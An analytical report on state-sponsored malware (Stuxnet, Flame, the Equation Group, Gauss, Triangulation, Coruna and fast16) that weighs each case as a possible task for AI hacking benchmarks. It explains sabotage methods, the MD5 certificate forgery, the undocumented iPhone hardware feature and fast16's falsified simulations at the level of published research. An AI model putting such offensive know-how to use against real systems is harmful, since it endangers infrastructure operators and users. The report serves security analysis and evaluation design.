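The argument lasted until 26 February 2013, when McDonald and colleagues at Symantec described Stuxnet 0.5, an older version that had been on VirusTotal since 2007. Its second payload is complete, and they found the missing routine that builds the absent data from labels in the plant's engineering files. Symantec had been right that the data belonged to Stuxnet and that the payload could not run properly in the later versions. But the payload that looked unfinished was left over from a complete attack, so Langner had also been right to treat it as a serious weapon.

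The same routine gave the best evidence yet of the target. Engineers label every valve and sensor in a plant, and Stuxnet 0.5 accepts only labels that follow a certain pattern, one part of which must name a module between A21 and A28. Public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The code also allows for 18 cascades in a module and 15 stages in a cascade, which fits what outsiders knew of the plant. It is hard to think of another site with this layout and these names, whereas fast motors have other uses.

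Version 0.5 also showed that the project began earlier than previously known. Symantec's oldest copy until then dated from June 2009, but the attackers had registered a control server for version 0.5 in November 2005. McDonald and colleagues relied on the registration date because most of the compilation dates in the file fell around 2001 and looked unreliable.

Langner brought the evidence together in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that November. He drew on press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit to Natanz that show the control-room screens. One screen showed running centrifuges as green dots and those the system had shut off as grey dots. Two dots were grey. Since Iran had released the picture anyway, Langner inferred that the operators were used to centrifuges failing. He also matched the numbers of certain pressure sensors in the plant to numbers in the code.

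His account of the plant explains why the attackers chose valves. The IR-1 centrifuge is an old, unreliable design, and Iran kept its cascades running by closing valves around each centrifuge that failed. When several failed close together, the pressure of the uranium gas in the others could rise, so Iran added more valves to release the excess. Stuxnet 0.5 used this protection system to attack the centrifuges by shutting valves on healthy machines, so that gas kept flowing in and could not get out. Meanwhile, the control room saw a looped 21-second recording of normal readings.

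Symantec's analysts needed outside help to understand enrichment, and McDonald and colleagues thank the institute for it.

Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) called Langner's work "the definitive analysis". The work deserves that description as an account of how the two attacks were meant to work, and it corrected a common mistake to which Langner himself had contributed. Only the valve attack played back false readings, but after Langner discovered the playback in 2010 and featured it in a well-known talk, most writers attributed it to the better-known attack on centrifuge speeds. The speed attack suspended the plant's control program, so any display that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed.

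The attackers' motives are less certain. Langner noticed that the valve code monitors the centrifuges closely and stops before a disaster, and he concluded that the attackers wanted to wear the machines out without arousing suspicion. The Institute for Science and International Security thought the attack could have been much more destructive. Its *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) calculates that one run might destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18 per cent, and perhaps more. The institute's analysts took the later switch to motor speeds as a sign that the attackers wanted more damage than the valves had given them. Langner offered other explanations, among them that somebody wanted to try something new. The code supports more than one of these readings, because it shows what the attack would do to the machines but not what result the people in charge would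 have considered a success.

### Did Stuxnet destroy 1,000 centrifuges?

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the institute's December 2010 report. Albright and colleagues found from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. They inferred that these machines had broken and offered Stuxnet as a reasonable explanation.

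Most of the trouble was in module A26. In June 2009 twelve of its 18 cascades were enriching uranium. By August the number had fallen to ten, and by November to six. In February 2010 the inspectors reported that eleven cascades, holding 1,804 centrifuges in total, were disconnected. The figure of 1,000 is an estimate, because the inspectors counted cascades out of use rather than broken machines.

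The timing is consistent with Stuxnet having caused the decline in A26, which began soon after the first known infection on 23 June 2009. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic agency said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". He denied that it had done any harm, but a few days later President Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

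The losses were also larger than usual. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year, which would be nearly 870 of the 8,692 installed at Natanz at its peak. Losing 1,000 in a few months is well above that rate, but a plant that already loses hundreds a year could conceivably lose that many in one winter without sabotage.

Albright and colleagues thought Iran might have built the centrifuges in module A26 badly, but that would not explain why they had run well for months before failing. Module A24 showed no comparable damage. If the two modules used different converters, Stuxnet would have attacked only one of them, but nobody outside Iran knew which converters either module had. The researchers were also unsure how much harm a single attack would do. Fifteen minutes might be too short for the rotors to reach the highest speed in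 the code, and separate safety systems might have saved some of them.

The version of Stuxnet that Symantec found most often appeared in March 2010, after the centrifuges were gone. If one of the known speed-changing versions did the damage, it must have been the June 2009 version, whose spread analysts know least about. The attackers may have released new versions in March and April 2010 because they were not satisfied with the results so far.

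Langner was more sceptical. In 2011 he said nobody could tell whether the objects that cameras recorded leaving the plant were damaged centrifuges or "oversize soda cans". He still had doubts in 2013, when he wrote that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause, since no information existed on how many controllers Stuxnet had infected. The institute, by contrast, stated as fact in its 2013 paper that the speed attack destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit, but it gave no new evidence.

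The valve attack is even harder to assess. The institute noted that up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed when Natanz first started up, which is close to its own estimate of what the attack could do. It added that incompetent operation could explain the crashes equally well.

There is fairly good evidence that Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Stuxnet probably contributed to this, but how many of them it destroyed is unknown. The worm seems to have had a modest effect on Iran's programme. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, though it stayed far below what the machines should have produced. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a February 2011 draft report in which the institute found that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched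 uranium.

People designing an AI hacking benchmark can therefore use the Stuxnet case to describe what the attackers' code was supposed to do to the machinery, but not to set a success rate. A tester who treated 1,000 broken centrifuges as the standard to match would be relying on the weakest figure in the case.

### What analysts got right, and how long the corrections took

| Claim | First made | What became of it | Time to correction |
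|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet uses an unpatched Windows flaw to spread on USB sticks | June 2010 | Right at once | None needed |
| Iran is the centre of the attack | Summer 2010 | Right at once | None needed |
| Stuxnet changes the code on Siemens controllers and hides the change | August 2010 | Right at once | None needed |
| It is a spying tool | July 2010 | Corrected to sabotage by September 2010 | About two months |
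| The target is Bushehr, or a pipeline or power plant | July to September 2010 | Corrected to the centrifuges at Natanz in November and December 2010 | Two to five months |
| The oldest version dates from June 2009 | September 2010 | Corrected in February 2013, with a copy from November 2007 | Two years and five months |
| The valve code is unfinished | February 2011 | Corrected in February 2013, when version 0.5 proved to contain all of it | Two years |
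| The data missing from the valve code may belong to the plant's software | February 2011 | Corrected in February 2013, because Stuxnet 0.5 builds the data itself | Two years |
| The speed attack plays back false readings | Late 2010 | Corrected in November 2013, because only the valve attack does so | Three years |
| Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges | December 2010 | Plausible, but neither confirmed nor refuted | Still open |

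## Reading the hardest parts: Flame, the Equation Group, Gauss and Triangulation

Symantec asked experts in industrial networks and centrifuges about the parts of Stuxnet it didn't understand. Four other cases involved something that very few people could have made, so there were fewer experts to ask. Flame used a forged Microsoft certificate. The Equation Group could rewrite hard drive firmware. Gauss had a payload that nobody could decrypt, and the attackers in Operation Triangulation used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. How much outside researchers could work out in each case depended mostly on what the attackers had left behind.

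### Flame's forged certificate

Windows installs an update only if it has a valid digital signature that traces back to Microsoft, and Flame had one. On a local network, an infected computer identified itself to neighbouring machines as the route to Microsoft's update site. When one of them requested updates, the infected computer sent Flame instead.

The forgery exploited a weakness in MD5, a function that turns a file of any length into a 128-bit number, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file should produce a completely different hash. When an authority signs a certificate, it signs the hash, so if two different files have the same hash (a collision), a signature on one is equally valid for the other. The attackers therefore needed two certificates with the same MD5 hash: a harmless one for Microsoft to sign, and one that would let them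 sign software. They could then move Microsoft's signature from the first to the second.

Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than 128-bit numbers, but a good hash function makes them impractical to find. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found the first MD5 collisions in 2004. The two files in each pair could differ only in a short stretch of random-looking data, so the method was of little use for forging a certificate, which has to say something different from the real one. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues published a "chosen-prefix" attack, which takes any two file beginnings and adds data to each until the hashes match. A year later Stevens and others used such an attack to create a fake certificate authority, and the industry began to ban MD5 from signatures.

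Microsoft was also moving away from MD5, but it overlooked a licensing service that still used it. Fillinger and Stevens note in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that attackers could use any certificate from this service against Windows Vista and earlier versions without a collision. They needed the advanced mathematics of a collision only to attack newer versions of Windows.

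### What one certificate revealed

On 3 June 2012 Microsoft disclosed that Flame had exploited "an older cryptography algorithm", and cryptographers guessed that this meant an MD5 collision. They could not check this by comparing the two colliding certificates, because only the malicious one was in circulation, and the harmless one has never been found.

Stevens, who works at the Dutch research institute CWI, had written a program in 2008 that could detect a collision from only one of the two files. *Counter-cryptanalysis* explains how it works. MD5 processes a file in blocks and updates an internal value after each one. To make two files end with the same value, an attacker must control how the two calculations differ along the way. Only a few patterns of difference between the blocks make this feasible. In every published attack, the two calculations also reach a step where they are either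 identical or differ in one simple, known way.

The program takes a block from the surviving file and assumes that the missing block differed from it in one of the known patterns. It then calculates the rest of the missing half, working backwards and forwards from the assumed difference. If both calculations end at the same value, an attacker almost certainly built the block for a collision. For MD5 the program tries 222 combinations, and an ordinary block has a negligible chance of passing by luck, about 222 in 2^128.

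The program took 0.03 seconds to analyse the Flame certificate. It found four consecutive blocks built for a collision and reconstructed the matching blocks of the lost certificate. The internal values of the two certificates differed in many places at first, and the four blocks gradually removed those differences, as in a chosen-prefix attack.

Stevens had expected to find his own attack, which had been available since 2009 in a free toolkit called HashClash. But the differences between the blocks were the ones Wang had used in 2004. In all four blocks, there was also an early step where all 32 bits of a working value differed between the two files. This doesn't help the search for a collision, and no known construction method would produce it. Stevens concluded that the attackers had developed their own variant. CWI announced the finding the same month and quoted him saying that the design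 "required world-class cryptanalysis".

The finding is unusually strong for this field because anyone with the certificate and the published method can repeat the test. It also doesn't depend on an anonymous official or on a guess about who the attackers were.

Stevens's closer examination made the attackers look less skilled. Each block has to meet many conditions on individual bits, and more conditions leave less freedom to find a block that works. The attackers' first block had 328 conditions in its opening steps. Stevens used HashClash to find a replacement with 266, and an ordinary desktop processor could produce one with about 276 in 15 seconds.

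### What the collision cost

Analysts measure the computation such an attack needs in MD5 compressions, each of which processes one block. Stevens first estimated a minimum of 2^44.3, or about 22 trillion. Nearly all of these were for the second block, which needed at least 2^44, and a preliminary search for a suitable starting point, which needed about 2^42.

Fillinger and Stevens later found a mistake in this estimate. Stevens had assumed that each block had to remove particular differences, but the blocks seem to have worked in pairs. The first two removed part of the difference and let much of the rest change at random, and the last two removed everything that remained. After correcting this and modelling the preliminary search properly, they calculated that an attack with the settings that best fit the certificate would take 2^49.3 compressions, or about 40,000 hours on one processor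 core. They also proved that no choice of settings for this kind of attack would bring the expected number of compressions below 2^46.6.

The last column of the table converts the other figures to core-hours at the same rate.

| Attack | MD5 compressions | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flame, Stevens's first minimum | 2^44.3 | about 1,250 |
| Stevens and colleagues' published attack of 2009 | 2^44.55 | about 1,500 |
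| Flame, proven minimum | 2^46.6 | about 6,200 |
| Flame, best fit | 2^49.3 | about 40,000 |
| A general search with no special technique | 2^64.85 | about 1.9 billion |

Flame's attack took about 27 times as much computation as the one academics had already published, by the best-fit estimate. A group with 560 cores could complete an attempt in three days, which Fillinger and Stevens consider within reach of a university.

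But the attackers probably needed many attempts. The licensing server added details to each certificate, including the time, and the attackers had to predict them before they started calculating. If they guessed wrong, the collision was useless. In *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, Sotirov (2012) judged that the forgery was probably 10 to 100 times more demanding than the fake authority of 2008. He asked whether the attackers had a faster method, more computers, or a position close to the server that made its timing easier to predict. At three days each, a hundred attempts would occupy 560 cores for 300 days.

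An anonymous reviewer suggested that the certificate also sets an upper limit on the attackers' resources, because they would not have needed to invent a new variant if they could have run the general search in a reasonable time. This is plausible but not conclusive, since the attackers seem to have done unnecessary work anyway. HashClash had been freely available since mid-2009, and the certificate became valid only on 19 February 2010. Stevens guesses that they began before HashClash appeared.

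Fillinger and Stevens doubt that the attackers were hiding better methods, since nobody outside knew at the time that a single certificate could reveal the technique behind it. Attackers who worried about this anyway could have used HashClash and revealed nothing. Fillinger and Stevens conclude that the work took significant expertise but shows no sign of superior techniques. The attackers seem to have wanted something that worked and left it unpolished.

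Some details still can't be determined because only one certificate survives. Fillinger (2013), in *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware*, rejected Stevens's explanation of how the attackers had used one shortcut. He proposed another but noted that nobody can test it conclusively with a single example. Researchers also don't know exactly how the attackers constructed their blocks.

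Flame offers an AI hacking benchmark a task with a clear outcome, since anyone can check whether two files have the same hash. But the tester would have to withhold HashClash, because otherwise the system could run it instead of devising a new variant.

### The firmware nobody recovered

A hard drive contains a small computer, run by software called firmware, that controls how the drive reads and writes data. The Equation Group, the attackers behind the Houston disc, had a module that could replace this firmware. Kaspersky's report *Equation Group: Questions and Answers* (2015) calls this the most sophisticated thing about the group.

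Kaspersky recovered two versions of the module, with compilation dates in 2010 and 2013. The older one handled six categories of drive and the newer one twelve, including products from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. Their version numbers were 3.0.1 and 4.2.0, so earlier versions may have existed that Kaspersky never saw. The module could install firmware that the operators supplied, and it gave the group's other tools access to hidden storage on the disk. An infection in the firmware survives wiping the drive and reinstalling Windows.

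It took Kaspersky months to establish this. Vitaly Kamluk, who worked there before his research on fast16, told the news site Threatpost that the module stood out because it contained the names of drive makers. His team then had to learn the commands that each maker's drives accept, many of them undocumented. Antiy also had the module, which its *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* lists among the components its analysts were examining.

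But the module was only the installer. Kamluk said that its code was not the sophisticated part and that Kaspersky did not have the rewritten firmware. He added that writing such firmware takes years to master, but he was judging something he had not seen. The firmware probably did exist, since the group would hardly have extended its installer to twelve categories of drive with nothing to install. How well it worked and what it did once installed are unknown.

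A copy would be hard to get even from a victim. Kaspersky explained on its company blog that software has to go through a drive's firmware to inspect it, so an infected drive can hide the infection. Somebody would have to remove the drive and give it to a specialist to extract the firmware. Kamluk thought very few people in the world could then find the malicious code.

Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the Equation Group and found the module on only a few of their machines. It concluded that the operators saved it for their most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances. That is probably right, but Kaspersky could count only the installers it detected. If the operators deleted the installer after using it, the infected drive would not have been counted.

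Nobody has explained how the group learned enough about so many drives. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky said the work required the makers' own source code and would be impossible with public information, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* Kamluk suggested the group may have used internal manuals, which an insider or another piece of malware might have stolen. Both men were reasoning from how difficult the task looked, and neither pointed to any trace of stolen documents. "Impossible" may be too strong, because Kamluk's team worked out some of the drives' private commands itself, though with the attackers' module as a guide. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, considered whether the drive makers had helped and found it hard to reach a reliable conclusion.

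Anyone turning this case into a benchmark task would have to decide whether to give the AI system the makers' documentation. The task is demanding programming even with the documentation, and without it the system would first have to reverse engineer a dozen products. The public record does not show whether the Equation Group had the documentation or reverse engineered the products.

### A payload locked to one machine

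The Equation Group's most advanced implant, GrayFish, decrypted part of itself with a key that it calculated from an identifier on the infected computer. An analyst who had that computer could repeat the calculation. Gauss used a similar method, but no analyst has had the right computer.

Most of Gauss was ordinary by the standards of state malware. The cryptographer Matthew Green found only two interesting things about it, a mysterious font it installed and an encrypted payload, in *On Gauss* (2012) on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering. Kaspersky (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May 2012, mostly in the Middle East.

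The payload was stored on infected USB sticks. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how the malware looks for its target. On each computer, it collects the names of folders where Windows looks for programs, and the names of installed programs' folders that begin with an unusual character, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or a tilde. It hashes pairs of these names, together with a fixed value, 10,000 times with MD5. If the result matches a value stored in the code, the malware uses the same pair to calculate the decryption key. If no pair matches, the payload stays encrypted.

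Reverse engineering alone cannot decrypt Gauss's payload, because the key is not in the file. Kaspersky's analysts understood every step of the calculation that produces the key and lacked only the names it takes as input. They could not work backwards from the stored MD5 hash either. MD5 is broken in the sense that people can construct two files with the same hash, as Flame's makers did, but this does not help anyone recover an unknown input from its hash. Trying every possible 128-bit key would take far too long. The only option left is to guess the names, and Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success.

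On 14 August 2012 Kaspersky appealed to "anyone interested in cryptology and mathematics" for help decrypting parts of Gauss. It published the method, the stored values from several variants and the first bytes of the encrypted sections. At the end of the year Jens Steube, the author of the password-cracking program Hashcat, released a free tool for cracking the encryption. It could test 489,000 pairs a second on one graphics card, over 30 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, according to Kaspersky's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012).

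That speed is enough only if an analyst has the right names on a list. With a million candidates for each of the two names, there are a trillion pairs, which the card could test in about 24 days. But if the unusual folder has an unknown ten-letter name from a 28-letter alphabet, the same card would need about 19,000 years, even with only a thousand candidates for the other name. A card a hundred times faster would still need 190 years, and each additional letter in the unknown name multiplies the time by 28.

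As of late 2026, nobody appears to have decrypted the Gauss payload. Kaspersky's appeal for help was still online that September, with no notice of a solution.

Kaspersky observed that the encrypted section was large enough to contain an attack on industrial machinery like Stuxnet's, and took the precautions as a sign of an important target. The inference from the precautions is reasonable, but the section's size shows only that such an attack would fit, as would many other things. Decrypting the section might not settle the question either. Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) reports that Kaspersky's Schouwenberg warned the contents might not reveal which computer configuration the attackers were looking for.

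To build the lock, the attackers must have known in advance which folders were on the target computer. The payload is useless for a benchmark because no tester has the answer. Failing to open it would not show that an AI system lacked skill, because the system would be missing a fact about that computer. An intelligence agency that had examined the computer could open the payload almost immediately.

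### Triangulation and the undocumented hardware

Kaspersky could see much more of Operation Triangulation, because the victims included its own staff. It noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its Wi-Fi network and spent more than six months investigating. On 27 December 2023, Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) presented the full attack at a conference in Hamburg. Their company had already found more than thirty zero-days that attackers were using against Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft products, and the three researchers called Triangulation the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen.

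The attack worked on versions of the iPhone's operating system up to iOS 16.2. It began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing its owner anything. The attackers used four zero-days:

- a flaw in an Apple-only font instruction that dated from the early 1990s, which let them run code on the phone
- a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gave them access to all of the phone's memory
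- a way around a hardware barrier that protects the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory
- a flaw in the Safari browser

The attackers had full control of the phone before they used the Safari flaw. They could have installed their spyware then, but instead they removed the traces of the break-in and opened an invisible browser window, where a web page checked whether the phone belonged to an intended victim. If it did, they broke in again through Safari, using a second kernel exploit that shared little code with the first, and installed the spyware.

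Kaspersky understood all of this except the way around the hardware barrier, which is supposed to hold even against an attacker who can already write to the kernel's memory. The attackers used a set of hardware registers, which are locations that software reads and writes to control a chip. Writing to them in the right way made the chip change the protected memory. Apple's own software did not use these registers. Larin searched Apple's lists of hardware addresses, its published source code, the kernel and other firmware, and found no reference to them.

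He worked out from other clues that most of the registers belonged to the graphics coprocessor. Their addresses were close to those of the coprocessor, and the exploit began by adjusting the power control for the graphics hardware. When he tried to access the registers, the coprocessor crashed almost at once. He also found the same feature in the M1 chip used in Macs. He monitored most of the relevant addresses while macOS was running and saw no sign that it used them.

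The attackers also had to send the chip a check value with each piece of data. Larin thought this was a simple custom hash that protected a debugging feature. Within two weeks of the talk, the hardware hacker Hector Martin worked out that the value was an error-correcting code, which lets a chip detect and repair damaged data. Kaspersky concluded from this, and from the feature's unstable behaviour in some of Larin's tests, that the feature gave direct access to the chip's cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The correction came quickly because Kaspersky had published the technical details and asked other researchers for explanations.

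Martin's discovery helped explain what the feature was for, but not how the attackers had found it. Larin had once exploited similar registers in PlayStation Blu-ray drives, where earlier firmware had shown how to use them. He doubted that any public Apple firmware had shown how to use this feature, though Apple might have revealed it by mistake and then removed the evidence.

The attackers could also have found it by experiment. Trial and error might have given them the values for the error-correcting code, but they would first have had to know that the feature existed. They would also have needed to work out where every register was, what it did, and the order in which to use them. Stolen documents or an insider would make this much easier to explain, but nothing Kaspersky found in the exploit points to either. Apple's fix blocked the addresses but gave no further clue, because the labels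 that normally identify the purpose of such addresses were obscured.

### The same exploit in other hands

On 4 March 2026 Google and the phone-security company iVerify described an iPhone hacking kit that its developers had named Coruna. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026), a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor had used the kit in targeted attacks, other attackers then planted it on websites in Ukraine, and it later turned up in financially motivated attacks in China. Some of the download links still worked when Google published its report, so Kaspersky was able to collect and decrypt all the components.

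Coruna exploited two of the flaws from Triangulation. The shared flaws alone were weak evidence of a connection, because their details had long been public and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing the original. The code was better evidence, because one of Coruna's five kernel exploits was an updated version of the one from Triangulation. It checked for processors and an iOS version released in late 2023, although Apple had fixed the flaws months earlier and the exploit could no longer work on up-to-date phones. Kaspersky's explanation was that all five exploits came from the same source code. The other four attacked different flaws and did need some of these checks, and the old exploit acquired the checks when somebody recompiled it.

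Whoever had the source code therefore kept developing it after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation, and two of the new exploits date from that period. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. This is the simplest explanation, although someone who bought or stole the source code could have continued the work. Shared authorship also would not establish who used the exploit against Kaspersky's staff.

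Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes press reports that point to an American contractor as the source of Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit. Two anonymous former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* reports that it is still unclear how the kit got out. Even if the former employees are right, their account does not explain how anyone learned about the hardware feature.

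Rocky Cole of iVerify said Coruna had cost millions of dollars to develop, but the criminals who used it needed little of the skill that went into it. The researchers who wrote exploits from the published details did something harder, and discovering the hardware feature was harder still. A benchmark would need to score these three tasks separately.

### How well outsiders understood each case

| Case | What outsiders established | What they still lack | Verdict |
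|---|---|---|---|
| Flame's certificate | How the forgery worked, that the attack was new, and roughly what it cost to compute | The harmless certificate and the exact method of constructing the blocks | Close to fully understood |
| Equation Group's firmware module | Which drives it could rewrite, and that infections would survive a reinstall | The rewritten firmware, and how the group learned about the drives | Understood in effect but not in origin |
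| Triangulation's hardware feature | How the attackers used it, and probably what it was for | How the attackers discovered it | Understood in effect but not in origin |
| Gauss's payload | How the lock works | The key, the contents and the target | Not understood |

Of the four, only Flame is close to fully understood, though its attackers' working methods are still partly inferred. The Equation Group's module barely belongs in the middle category. Kaspersky's researchers could run the Triangulation exploit and watch what it did to a phone, but no outsider has been able to examine a drive carrying the Equation Group's firmware.

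## A sample that resisted for years: fast16 and AI-assisted analysis

Analysts could read every instruction in fast16, unlike Gauss's payload, but they still could not tell what the program was for. It sabotages other software, which it recognises by fragments of code, so they first had to find that software.

### Nine years from a name to an explanation

The name fast16 became public in April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers leaked an NSA list of drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a target's computer. Zetter says the sample was uploaded in October of that year. Antiy says 2016 but cites no source. If Antiy is right, the uploader had the file before the leak made the name public.

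Guerrero-Saade found the sample in 2019, and its construction helps explain why he made no progress on it for years. The outer file looks like an unremarkable Windows service (a program that runs in the background) from the early 2000s. Inside it are encrypted scripts that control how the tool installs itself and spreads, a small component that reports new network connections, and a driver that runs in the core of the operating system and changes files as the computer reads them. Rootkits also do this, and most human analysts who examined fast16 initially mistook it for one, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, which republishes a SentinelOne article from July 2026.

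AI models made the same mistake. Kamluk gave the sample to five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and let them work alone. At best they concluded that it was a rootkit, and they could not move beyond that conclusion. They did much better as assistants. Kamluk's analysis had taken three weeks of full-time work. A less experienced analyst using Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do the job in eight to ten hours. If three weeks means 120 working hours, that is 12 to 15 times as fast. The comparison probably overstates how much the models helped, since Kamluk already knew where the analysis should lead.

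AI's role in the original discovery is harder to determine. In Zetter's account, years of failure ended when the two researchers turned to AI. SentinelOne explained its reasoning in April 2026 without mentioning AI. Antiy quotes an unnamed colleague in Silicon Valley who drew the opposite lesson from the case, that human experts remain irreplaceable. None of these accounts shows which steps depended on a model.

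### From 101 rules to three programs

SentinelOne's researchers searched for early uses of Lua because they wondered whether the spying tools that contain it had a common origin. Lua is a programming language that lets operators add functions to an implant without rebuilding it. The researchers found no sign of a common origin, but they did find a file from August 2005 that used Lua three years before the earliest Flame samples.

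A compiler can leave in a program the folder path of a companion file used for debugging. The path in this file ended in "fast16" and ran through a folder for drivers, although the file was not a driver. The researchers followed up this mismatch and found the driver itself, compiled six weeks earlier. A forger could plant a path, but the outer file also contains the driver, so the connection between the two does not depend on the path. The path matters more because it links the file to the name on the NSA list.

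The driver works from a table of 101 rules, most of which describe a short run of instructions in another program. When the computer reads a matching program from disk, the driver records a location in it or inserts code. It considers only programs built with a particular Intel compiler, so the attackers knew which compiler their target was built with. Most of the inserted code redirects the program, but one larger block does arithmetic on three sets of numbers, which would not help malware spread, hide or steal. The researchers concluded that the tool was meant to make its target produce wrong results.

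The rules were in effect the attackers' own description of the target, so the researchers turned them into search signatures and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA, the Chinese structural package PKPM and the water-modelling program MOHID. SentinelOne cited public reports that Iran had used LS-DYNA in research relevant to nuclear weapons, but it could not confirm the target. It published the signatures so others could search too.

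Two matches out of 101 is a low threshold, and two of the three candidates turned out to be coincidences. An AI model that SentinelOne was testing later replayed the rules on a larger collection of software and found that the rules made a meaningful sequence of changes in LS-DYNA. In PKPM and MOHID, they produced only scattered fragments, often where the compiler had generated routine code. A search like this can also find only what is in the collection, and SentinelOne did not have the version of AUTODYN that Symantec later thought was a target.

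### Which simulation?

Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, began analyzing the payload within days of the announcement. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* explains how the code waits until a simulation has advanced far enough and then replaces its results with a distorted curve. Santamarta could not tell whether the code was tracking pressure, time or something else. He guessed that the code made a material look stronger than it was, so that something built from the material would fail early, and he doubted that anyone would ever identify the process being simulated. His reading of the logic was good and shows how far a skilled analyst can get with the code alone.

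Symantec identified the process the following month. The code checks which mathematical model the user has chosen for the simulation, and most of the models it accepts describe high explosives. LS-DYNA and AUTODYN number their models differently, and the code uses the right numbers for each package. This is strong evidence that both were targets, because a chance match would be unlikely to fit two separate numbering schemes. The code also sets a condition on the material that the explosives act on, and Symantec concluded that only a simulation of a nuclear weapon would meet it. The team also ran a simulation with the tampering in place and saw the results change.

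Symantec thanks the Institute for Science and International Security for its expertise but does not say which findings depended on it. The Stuxnet analysts had also needed the institute's help, to recognise that a number in the code was a centrifuge's speed. In both cases, few malware analysts could have interpreted the number in the code, though any of them could have extracted it.

The nuclear purpose is close to certain, but the target country is less certain because nothing in the code identifies one. David Albright, the institute's president, told Zetter that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He thought the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed pointed to Iran, where academic publications show that engineers were using both packages. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran, but the "likely" in her headline is closer to what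 Albright told her. Symantec also told her that fast16 may attack a third program, which the company could not identify.

### What support for ten builds suggests

Symantec sorts the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. Rebuilding a program changes its instructions, so the attackers probably needed a copy of every build they targeted. The method of falsifying results also varies between builds, and Symantec suggests the attackers adapted it to whatever the engineers were simulating at the time.

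The groups are in an odd order, with rules for an older version after rules for a newer one. Symantec speculates that engineers saw strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, so the attackers had to cover that version too. Vikram Thakur told Zetter that the attackers may have received new intelligence each time the engineers switched.

This is plausible, but it assumes that the programmers added the groups in the order they appear. Even if they did, they might have obtained the older version late, or discovered a second team that still used it. A long list of builds could also be a sign of poor intelligence, since attackers who did not know which version the engineers had would want to cover all of them. The narrow conditions for starting the sabotage are better evidence, because they show that the attackers knew what kind of simulation to expect, whether or not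 they were following each upgrade as it happened. An AI hacking task that supplied the right software builds would leave out this intelligence gathering.

The companies also drew broad conclusions from a few leftover revision markers, which follow a convention from Unix systems of the 1970s and 1980s. SentinelOne took them as a sign of long-serving engineers from a high-security government or military background, and Antiy took them as proof of an organised team. But plenty of ordinary software teams tracked revisions by 2005, so the markers show little more than that somebody on the project still used an old convention.

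### Five years before Stuxnet?

SentinelOne's title puts fast16 five years before Stuxnet. Zetter calls the two tools contemporaneous, and Antiy says SentinelOne's claim is factually wrong. The gap depends on which event in Stuxnet's history marks its beginning. The table counts from June 2005, the date of fast16's oldest known component.

| Event in Stuxnet's history | Date | Time after fast16's oldest component |
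|---|---|---|
| Attackers register a control server | November 2005 | 5 months |
| Sabotage test in the United States | Early 2006 | Under a year |
| First known copy | November 2007 | 2 years 5 months |
| First version to spread widely | June 2009 | 4 years |
| Public discovery | June 2010 | 5 years |

SentinelOne's figure is correct only if it compares fast16's build date with the date Stuxnet became public. The two dates should be of the same kind, and on that basis Zetter and Antiy are right. Fast16 is still more than two years older than any copy of Stuxnet that analysts have recovered. No outsider knows when its operators first used it, but Zetter takes its appearance on the NSA list as a sign that they did.

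### What the engineers would have noticed

SentinelOne expected small, systematic errors. Antiy said the changes fell beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, a figure that is not in SentinelOne's report. Symantec's analysis rules out Antiy's figure, because the tool can cut some results to a small fraction of their true value.

Albright told Zetter that engineers would probably not have found a drop of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. This is compatible with Symantec's finding, because in two of the tool's three methods the reduction grows gradually once it begins. If a simulation ended soon after that, the error would have been small. But fast16 changes some values and not others that should change with them, so Symantec thinks an expert might have spotted the inconsistency. Thakur adds that in 2005 few people would have suspected the computer.

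Zetter and Albright believe that the false figures made a sound design look like a failure. Symantec is more cautious. In its report, it says the figures could have done that, made a failed design look sound, or just given strange results, and it expects that any of these would have delayed the work. No engineer who used the affected software has publicly described the experience, so we can only judge between these accounts by reasoning about the code.

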